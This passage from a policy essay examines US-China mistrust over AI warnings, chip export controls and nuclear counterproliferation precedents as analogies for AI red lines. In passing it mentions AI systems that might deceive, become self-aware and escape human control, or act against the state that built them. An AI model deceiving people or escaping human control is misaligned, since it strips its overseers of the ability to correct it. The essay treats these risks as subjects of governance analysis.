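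## How Washington and Beijing read each other's warnings about AI

B may believe A's threat and still refuse to stop if it thinks A's warnings of danger are a pretext for holding B back. There are no public threats of force to study, so the best evidence of how either government would interpret a red line is how people in each country have reacted to the other's warnings about AI.

### Which government is more cautious

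Chinese leaders sound more worried than the White House about losing control of AI. In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". President Donald Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

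Similar fears appear in Chinese policy documents. According to China Daily, a Chinese framework on AI risks does not rule out that future systems might become self-aware and try to escape human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) finds growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese roadmap for AI standards. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark for AI models in February 2026.

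The fear doesn't seem urgent, though. *AI Safety in China #24*, an earlier edition of the same newsletter, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term, in the think tank's view. The State Council wants AI to reach 70 per cent of China's society and economy within two years, and China Media Project observes that companies and provincial governments often put growth ahead of safety. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the country's greatest advantage was having more factories and more uses for AI, not building the largest model.

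A government can use AI everywhere and still have a low danger threshold. For example, it could put level-3 systems in every factory but refuse to build level 5. Neither Chinese leaders nor the Trump administration has publicly named a level at which they would stop, and Xi's statements are consistent with a threshold of either 5 or 9.

Opinion in the United States is also more divided than Trump's statements suggest. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September that their companies were slowing AI development as a precaution, while Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins." A president who agreed with the two companies could give the United States the lower danger threshold.

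Washington is the more cautious state when the danger is what foreigners might do with AI. It has restricted China's access to chips for years, and in June 2026 it demanded that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on national security grounds. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline worldwide because it could not reliably check who its users were. Washington's caution concerned who had access to the models, so it did not amount to a danger threshold in the strict sense.

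Neither country fits the role of A, the more cautious state, very well. China comes closer on loss of control, at least in what its leaders say. But China is behind in the race, and a slower race would suit it whether or not its leaders were afraid. The United States has put more pressure on its rival, but the US president has said he doesn't want to slow down.

### American warnings as seen from China

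The clearest example of a warning being read as a pretext came after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September 2026. Amodei argued for slowing frontier AI development to allow time to manage its risks, and wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China. Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), said the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned more generally that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

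This is an imperfect test of how China would receive a warning from the American government, because Amodei runs a company and Trump played down the call for a slowdown the next day. The editorial writers also did not have to infer a motive, since Amodei wrote openly that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on its remote use of data centres abroad.

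In the same editorial, Global Times said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. It therefore attacked Amodei's remedy without denying the danger. In the earlier example, B became suspicious of A because B thought level 6 was safe. But China can become suspicious even when the two sides agree about the danger, because the warning comes with a demand for chip limits.

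Suppose a Chinese official thinks an American who warns about loss of control is equally likely to be either frightened of AI or trying to contain China. A frightened American might ask for chip limits half the time, since chips are among the easiest parts of AI to restrict. One who wants containment would ask 95 per cent of the time. If the American asks for chip limits, the official should raise the probability that the motive is containment from 50 to 66 per cent, even if the official fears AI as much as the American claims to.

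Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the American non-profit Asia Society, describes the difficulty from the Chinese side. If Washington wants help with the safety of the most advanced AI while limiting China's access to the computing power it needs, Lee asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee thinks neither country wants the other to control a technology it depends on.

Some Chinese commentators distrust even an invitation to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported that when news of an official AI dialogue broke in July 2026, state media and columnists took it as a sign that Washington feared losing its lead. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted that the talks would produce a few "toothless" clauses on risk and no concession on chips, and accused the United States of seeking global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. A Global Times commentary said that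 Washington no longer expected to knock China out in one blow and was trying to keep its advantage for as long as possible.

Chinese state newspapers report what the government is content for readers to believe, which may differ from what its leaders think in private. Chinese opinion also varies. An assessment from Fudan University (2026), written after Trump visited Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI promising.

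Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to MAIM, so there is little direct evidence that they understand its threats as Hendrycks and colleagues intend. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts generally consider the spread and use of AI as important as the power of the best models, and expect open-source models to bring China lasting influence abroad. A government that thinks this way has less reason to fear losing nearly all its power when a rival reaches one particular level of AI capability, and that fear is the first step in Delaney's version of the argument. Such a government might also distrust an American red line at that level, because it wouldn't see why the level was special.

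### Chinese warnings as seen from the United States

American officials tend to doubt that China would act on its own warnings. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, quoted the remark and argued that the administration should at least try to discuss the pace of AI development with China.

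Others look at how China's proposals would benefit the Chinese government. According to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), the global framework China promotes puts sovereignty and state control first and makes no commitments to certain individual rights. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China Media Project expects it to resemble an existing AI network with South-East Asian countries, which a Communist Party official presented as a way to build "a China-ASEAN community of common destiny".

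Xi's fear of losing control could be sincere even if all these objections are right. Bessent's remark would be true if Xi were frightened but unwilling to fall further behind, and a frightened government could still design an international body to suit itself. The two countries would therefore need different evidence to ease their suspicions. China would want evidence that an American safety demand was really about safety, while the United States would want to see China choose not to build something it could have built.

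Many Americans also regard Chinese AI as the danger. In November Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the White House had earlier accused Chinese entities, in a memo, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that people in the United States commonly assume cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible, and that technology leaders blame China for the race when the fiercest pressure on them comes from each other. If so, Bessent is wrong about what prevents a pause, and an American slowdown would depend less on trusting China than he suggests.

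### What the two governments have agreed

Despite this distrust, the governments have begun to talk. Asia Times, citing Reuters, described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries under Trump, which means they held none in 2025. The nearest thing that year was a speech at Davos in which one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained AI competition (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

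*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the first dialogue took place while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name does not mean that either government has accepted a limit on superintelligence.

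In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two countries had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In an interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said competition over AI would not affect that agreement.

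These agreements count against the strongest form of the pretext reading. If Chinese leaders thought all American talk of AI danger was a trick, they would have little reason to set up a channel for hearing more of it. But the agreements require little of either side. A rule about who starts a military operation restricts how states use AI but lets them build systems as capable as they like. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for an alert. In mid-November there was still no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

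Mistrust only partly explains this vagueness. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreements between leaders achieve little unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. Without them, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". The lack of such agencies would also weaken a red line, because B could hardly stay below a level its own officials did not know how to measure.

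Scientists have gone further than their governments. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other Chinese and Western researchers in Shanghai in a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. That October, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. Chinese officials would find it harder to dismiss an American warning as a foreign invention if it repeated what these scientists have said. That would help only if the scientists had influence in Beijing and the United States did not announce new chip export controls along with the warning.

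### Chip controls as a test of pressure

American chip controls are the closest thing to a real test of coercion short of force. For years they have raised the cost of Chinese AI and slowed its supply of hardware, as sabotage would. But their supporters mainly justify them by military and strategic advantage. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party "close the gap with the United States in AI" (Chhabra 2025). The controls can therefore show how China reacts to pressure, but not how it would react to a limit set out of sincere concern about AI's dangers.

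The controls also lack the promise that a deterrent threat needs, because Washington has never offered to lift them if Chinese companies stay below a certain level of capability. They also affect more than the military. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A shortage of chips that slows a Chinese weapons programme also slows Chinese factories and hospitals, which makes it easy to see the policy as an attack on the whole economy.

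The United States banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies responded partly by smuggling chips and training models in South-East Asian data centres. AsiaOne reported that on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department took steps to limit China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A Chinese company that lost this computing power would probably release new models more slowly but, like a sabotaged project, could still eventually reach a feared level of capability.

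The evidence on whether earlier controls slowed China is mixed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that China's best models were once an estimated 12 to 14 months behind America's and are now two to three months behind, although the controls became stricter in that time.

Chinese companies might have caught up without the controls, so a shrinking gap does not prove that the controls had no effect. Anthropic argues that the controls have held back Chinese hardware, but that Chinese companies have worked around the shortage and kept up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the total computing power of chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will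 equal 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. (That percentage would halve if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed the same.) The November restrictions will test Anthropic's argument by limiting one of these workarounds.

Pressure has also encouraged China to replace American technology. Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. The commentators in Asia Times expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Some companies have already adopted designs that need less computing power, such as "mixture of experts" models, which send each query only to the most relevant parts of the network.

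ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that US chip export controls may speed up the growth of an independent Chinese chip industry and so protect China from later controls. If dangerous AI arrives in two years, a temporary chip shortage could delay China at the critical time, but if it takes more than a decade, the United States may by then have lost the leverage it would most want.

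Pressure seems to have both slowed China's hardware development and encouraged substitutes. There is less evidence that it made Chinese developers race towards more dangerous systems than they would otherwise have built. They had strong commercial reasons to match American models anyway, and the efficiency methods they adopted would have saved money even with plenty of chips.

China may soon restrict access to its own technology too. Hsu writes in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that the Chinese government spent three years giving away its most capable AI, but that officials have reportedly been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to it. If Beijing justified such limits as a safeguard against misuse, Americans could easily see that explanation as a pretext, because the same limits would help China keep any lead it gained.

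## What happened when states threatened to stop rivals' nuclear programmes

Chip controls make B's project slower and more expensive, whereas A would be threatening to destroy it. The closest precedents for such a threat concern nuclear weapons. Several governments have judged a rival's nuclear programme too dangerous to continue, and some have bombed it. Iran is the best first case because Israel and the United States both threatened its programme but set different thresholds for acting.

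### Iran under two red lines

At the United Nations in September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. Iran would reach the line when it had enough medium-enriched uranium for one weapon. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1 per cent in nature to about 90 per cent in a weapon. Iran was enriching some uranium to 20 per cent, which it said it needed for a research reactor. Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, estimates that reaching 20 per cent takes roughly 90 per cent of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

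Most analysts took the line to mean about 250 kg of this uranium in gas form. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) mentioned unconfirmed reports of 240 kg, and thought about 200 kg might be enough, depending on how Iran arranged its centrifuges. The Obama administration drew its line at a nuclear weapon, so Iran could have gone well past Israel's limit without crossing the American one.

Iran stayed below the lower line. In *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline*, Kimball, Thielmann and Davenport (2012) calculated that Iran could reach one bomb's worth by May 2013, based on a stock of 91.4 kg in August 2012 and production of 14.8 kg a month. At that pace it would have had about 313 kg by November 2013, but inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found about 196 kg. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013), Iran had by then produced 410.4 kg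 in all and had processed the rest further, much of it into oxide for reactor fuel.

An interim agreement with six world powers that same month required Iran to get rid of the remainder by mid-2014. The IAEA (2014) reported that Iran had diluted it or converted it to oxide. Iran therefore stayed below Israel's line for 14 months because of the threat and whatever else was restraining it, and for several more years under negotiated limits.

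Some of Iran's behaviour looks deliberate. It stopped converting gas to oxide between 20 August and 5 November 2013, partly for maintenance, and diplomats told Ynetnews that the stock might have risen well above 200 kg in that time. Iran then converted enough within days that the next IAEA report showed a rise of only about 10 kg. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment thought Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack. Mark Fitzpatrick, a proliferation expert in London, gave a compatible explanation, that Iran's new president, Hassan Rouhani, wanted his first IAEA report to look restrained before talks resumed.

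But the speech cannot have started the conversion, because the stock had already shrunk slightly between May and August 2012 (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, said that autumn that Iran had turned into fuel nearly 40 per cent of the uranium it had enriched to 20 per cent. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs cites this as the reason the matter had become less urgent. Iran had a reactor to fuel and hoped to negotiate an end to heavy sanctions. Earlier Israeli warnings may also have played a part, since reports of a limit were circulating before Netanyahu spoke.

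To illustrate how much the episode should count as evidence, suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a 50 per cent chance that fear of Israel was controlling the size of Iran's stock. If it was, the stock had a 95 per cent chance of staying under the limit; if not, it had a 60 per cent chance, because reactor fuel and diplomacy might still have kept it there. Seeing the stock stay low should then raise the observer's estimate from 50 to 61 per cent.

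Iran had ignored at least one earlier warning. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Israeli officials had urged Washington to consider destroying the underground plant at Fordow if Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent there. Iran did so, but nobody bombed the plant for more than 13 years.

Iran also kept advancing in ways that Netanyahu's 2012 line did not cover, such as producing uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. According to Allison, this uranium already represents about 70 per cent of the work towards a bomb. In November 2013 Iran had 7,154 kg of it as gas, enough for several bombs after further enrichment. It had also installed about a thousand faster centrifuges but was not yet running them. Shashank Joshi, a British analyst quoted in NDTV's *Iran nuclear fuel move may avert mid-year crisis*, said that such a specific limit left Iran free to produce anything up to it,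 and that if Iran exceeded it, Israel would have to "choose between humiliation or war".

That may explain why Israelis disagreed about whether Iran had crossed the line. In April 2013 Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that it had. Netanyahu insisted that it had not (The Forward, *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*). Arms Control Wonk (2013) traces the dispute to the oxide, which Iran might be able to turn back into gas within days. If the oxide counted, Iran was over the limit. Netanyahu had promised to act if Iran crossed the line, so he had good reason not to count the oxide if he wanted to avoid acting.

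The American line left states even more room to advance their programmes, because a state can do almost everything needed for a bomb and still say it has no weapon. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. In the late 1960s Israel promised Washington that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and Israeli negotiators argued that an untested, unannounced bomb would not count.

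Iran's conduct in 2012 and 2013 is the best evidence for the view that the lower threshold binds the rival. Iran did not share Israel's view of its programme, yet it stayed under Israel's limit, not just Washington's. But Israel's limit covered only one material in one chemical form. If A had announced an equally narrow limit at level 5, B might have obeyed it while bringing every other part of its project up to level 6.

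### The line fails, and two wars follow

A wider agreement in 2015 limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. In April 2021 there was an explosion at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which Iran blamed on Israel. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. The timing fits the view that sabotage leads a target to speed up its programme. But Iran was also bargaining over sanctions, and a more alarming uranium stockpile gave it more to offer in return for relief.

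The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The line Israel had drawn at the United Nations in 2012 was one bomb's worth of less enriched material. Iran had passed that line years earlier without an Israeli air strike on its enrichment plants, so Israel's threshold for acting was evidently far higher.

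Israel attacked that day, and the United States joined later that month. Netanyahu said that Iran had begun to turn its uranium into weapons, but The Irish Times (2025) reported that experts were doubtful, and in March American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a bomb. Attacking had also become less dangerous for Israel, which had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024. In the terms used earlier, K had fallen while p was rising.

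The American line had also moved. In August 2024, Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, was still urging Washington to work out how to identify and declare a red line short of a finished weapon. In May 2025, Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, called any enrichment a red line. Iran would have breached that line even if it had kept to Obama's limit. A rival that saw this would have reason to doubt that staying below level 5 today would protect it from a later demand to go back to level 3.

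Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes all but one of Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged by the bombing. Iran had told the IAEA about the remaining plant, a new one, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombs fell. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Before the war, inspectors had measured Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency could not establish the present size or location of the 60 per cent stock.

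The first campaign was not enough, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) lists mostly military headquarters, air defences, airfields and missile sites as targets, but *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that nuclear facilities were hit too. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz.

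After an April ceasefire, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June. American officials said it would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Diluting uranium is hard to undo, but a president can quickly withdraw a waiver. The two sides missed the 17 August deadline they had set for a final agreement.

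In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief said the country's enriched uranium would stay there. In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran did not trust the United States but had not ruled out talks, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

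Defenders of preventive action can fairly point out that Iran is not publicly known to have built a bomb. But they cannot show how far Iran now is from one, because threats and bombing have removed most of the means of checking. The attackers have already bombed Iran twice, and they may have to choose between trusting it and bombing it again.

### Iraq after Osirak

Israel's raid on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, was for many years the favourite example of a successful strike. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began operating. Barak later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. *The Challenges of U.S. Preventive Military Action* puts the delay at several years, citing the reactor's central role in the programme and its exposure to attack. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, and Dick Cheney,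 then secretary of defence, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the war easier.

Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Iraq's Osiraq reactor was never likely to produce a bomb. Estimates of its annual plutonium output ranged from about 1 kg (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). Even the most sophisticated small bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed five years of full operation by the lowest estimate and less than eight months by the highest. French technicians were always at the site, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

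After the raid, Saddam Hussein took the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back into favour and set out to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a smaller, tenfold increase. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, while it enriched uranium elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught Iraq how to scatter and disguise its factories. American air strikes in 1991 missed large parts of the programme because the United States did not know where to look.

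The best argument for the raid is that it closed the plutonium route and pushed Iraq into enrichment, which proved very difficult. By August 1990 Iraq had a single working centrifuge, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994. Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources that became available later and finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical path but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer considers Iraq's stronger effort more important than the slower path, in a passage that Carpenter and Grufman quote.

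Reiter acknowledges that other Iraqi insiders accused Khidhir Hamza, one of the scientists he draws on, of lying or exaggerating. Everyone also has to guess what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, quotes Saddam telling aides before the raid that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Saddam might eventually have funded a serious programme, but it seems unlikely that he would have started one in 1981, during the war with Iran, without something to prompt him.

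Osirak is the clearest case of an attack that strengthened a half-hearted project. It is weaker evidence about threats, because Israel's public warnings went mainly to France, whose government ignored them, and Israel never gave Saddam a stated limit that he could have obeyed. Israeli agents had tried lesser measures first, a little like the escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. They planted a false patent, blew up reactor parts in France and probably murdered scientists. None of this stopped the project or persuaded Saddam to drop it.

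### Syria, and two attacks that never came

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have built another. Ramberg takes the case as a sign that force can end a programme if the target lacks the scientists to start again. Israel said nothing about the raid for more than ten years, which spared Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, the embarrassment of having to respond. A state that had announced a red line could hardly stay silent in the same way.

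The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is, a pattern that fits both raids. A state with little nuclear technology may find rebuilding too expensive. A state halfway along might give up or try harder. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince its leaders that they need a weapon. The brief put Iran in this last group. The United States and China would be in the equivalent group for AI, since each has the engineers, chips and money to replace a wrecked training run.

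The United States faced a similar decision over China in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy was alarmed at the prospect of a Chinese bomb, and his officials studied how to stop it. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint pressure on China, but he was not interested. Planners in the State Department argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power and that bombing would only postpone it. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test a bomb was better than attacking without provocation, and China tested one the next month.

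The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons while China was poor and had none, yet Washington held back. A state should therefore be cautious about assuming that a fearful rival will act. The episode fits the view that the less fearful state sets the pace. But Washington's restraint made sense because it could live with a Chinese bomb and deter its use, as later events showed.

North Korea came closer to war in the spring of 1994, when it removed fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. It could have extracted plutonium for several bombs from the fuel, and the Pentagon drew up plans to destroy the site. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in South Korea, as warning that after a raid like the one on Osirak the North Koreans "will be coming south". North Korea could deter an attack without a nuclear weapon, because its artillery could reach Seoul.

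Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

This case can be cited in support of both main positions. North Korea stopped after the United States had made serious preparations for war, as the lower-threshold view would predict. But it stopped only when it was also offered something, and the Belfer Center brief counts the years of the freeze as evidence for engagement. Nobody can say whether the threat or the offer would have worked alone. The freeze does show that a limit can hold for eight years against a determined government and still not prevent it from eventually getting a bomb.

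### What larger studies add

Five cases are too few to settle much. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested which conditions made this more likely, and prior violent conflict between the two states had a clear effect. The estimate was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, a result that would occur about once in 200 times if past violence made no difference. In 2020, other researchers got the same estimate from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of data.

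Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that attacks were more likely if the target was highly autocratic and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. States accepted serious consequences when they thought a particular rival's bomb would seriously threaten them.

This finding gives some support to the view that A's threat would be believable. It is a little surprising given 1964 and 1994, when American officials worried a great deal about the consequences of an attack. The difference may be partly because the study groups governments that seriously considered an attack but decided against it, as the United States did with China in 1964, with governments that dropped bombs. B would care very much whether A was going to attack or only consider it.

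Applied to AI, the findings have different implications for the United States and China. The two countries' interests diverge, but they have not fought each other since the Korean War. China is more autocratic, so the pattern would make an American attack on a Chinese project more likely than the reverse. This fits poorly with versions of MAIM in which China is the fearful state that does the enforcing.

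States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes less often than they have talked about doing so. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941, all on states without nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars already under way, such as the 1991 raids on Iraq. The Belfer Center brief found only three limited attacks outside such bombing campaigns: on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor.

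### Threats that leave no trace

A more serious gap is that the record omits the most successful threats, because a target that never begins the forbidden project causes no crisis. Historians write about Iraq and Iran, but not about governments that briefly considered building a bomb and decided that the United States would not allow it.

Suppose 100 governments are tempted to start a nuclear weapons programme. Threats deter 80 of them from starting. The other 20 start, and 5 of those later give up under pressure. Someone who studies only the 20 visible confrontations would find that threats succeed 25 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 85 per cent because threats also stopped the 80 governments that never started.

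Nicholas Miller makes a similar argument about American sanctions in *Stopping the Bomb* (2018). States that depended on the United States mostly avoided starting nuclear programmes once they knew they would be sanctioned for it. The states that went ahead had the least to lose, so sanctions look weak if one counts only the cases in which Washington imposed them. The same reasoning could apply to threats of force.

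This argument can also overstate how well threats work. If 70 of those 80 quiet governments had never wanted a bomb, threats stopped only 10 of them, and the success rate among the 30 that were tempted is 50 per cent. Silence alone does not show whether a state was deterred or uninterested. Iran in 2012 and 2013 is a valuable case because it had the means and some motive to go further, and inspectors recorded it stopping just short, though there are other explanations for why it stopped.

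Selection also biases the record in the other direction, because governments bomb programmes when they expect to avoid serious consequences. Attacks therefore disproportionately involve weak targets and favourable moments. Israel did not strike Iran in 2013 but did in 2025, after Iran's defences had collapsed. Such cases make preventive action look easier than it would be against an equally powerful rival.

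### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than the states that attacked them, and none had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. This difference mostly supports the view that the less fearful state sets the pace, because it makes A's threat harder to believe and B's project easier to rebuild.

B's nuclear weapons also weaken the argument that threats speed up a race. Saddam wanted a bomb after 1981 partly because he had nothing else that could deter Israel. B can already deter an invasion, so an attack on its data centres would give it less reason to see advanced AI as its only protection. B might still speed up its AI work if it thought AI could make A's cyberattacks harmless.

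Iran was able to keep its uranium stock within a few dozen kilograms of Israel's limit because uranium can be weighed and both governments could read the same IAEA tables. Even then, they argued about oxide, and estimates of the amount needed for a bomb ranged from 200 to 250 kg. AI capability can't be measured this way, so B could cross level 5 without knowing it, or stay below it and be unable to prove it. Computing power, which the MIRI draft treaty would limit, is the nearest equivalent to kilograms, but better algorithms can get more capability from the same amount.

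A vague line weakens the case that the lower threshold governs and helps both rival views, because it is easier to cross gradually and easier to take for a pretext. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that the United States and its allies focused on tangible indicators in Iran and gave too little thought to what Iran was trying to achieve. This suggests that precise lines were less useful than they seemed. A state that counted only chips could make the same mistake about B.

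The last difference makes the lower threshold more likely to bind. Iran's leaders had no reason of their own to fear completing a bomb, because a bomb in storage cannot decide to act against the country that built it. B could come to fear that its own AI would do so, and A would then need a much smaller threat, or none at all, to make B stop.

The same difference makes A more likely to act if B is not persuaded. In 1964 American officials could let China test its bomb because they could still deter China from using it. A state that fears loss of control has no such fallback. But B would have to believe that A sees it this way. If B thinks level 6 is safe, A's refusal to accept it may look like Israel's refusal to accept Osirak, a reactor that the CIA estimated would have needed five years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

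## How a cautious state could show that its threat is about danger

If B suspects that A's real aim is containment, A has to do something that a state seeking containment would be unwilling to do, because insisting that it is afraid can't remove the suspicion.
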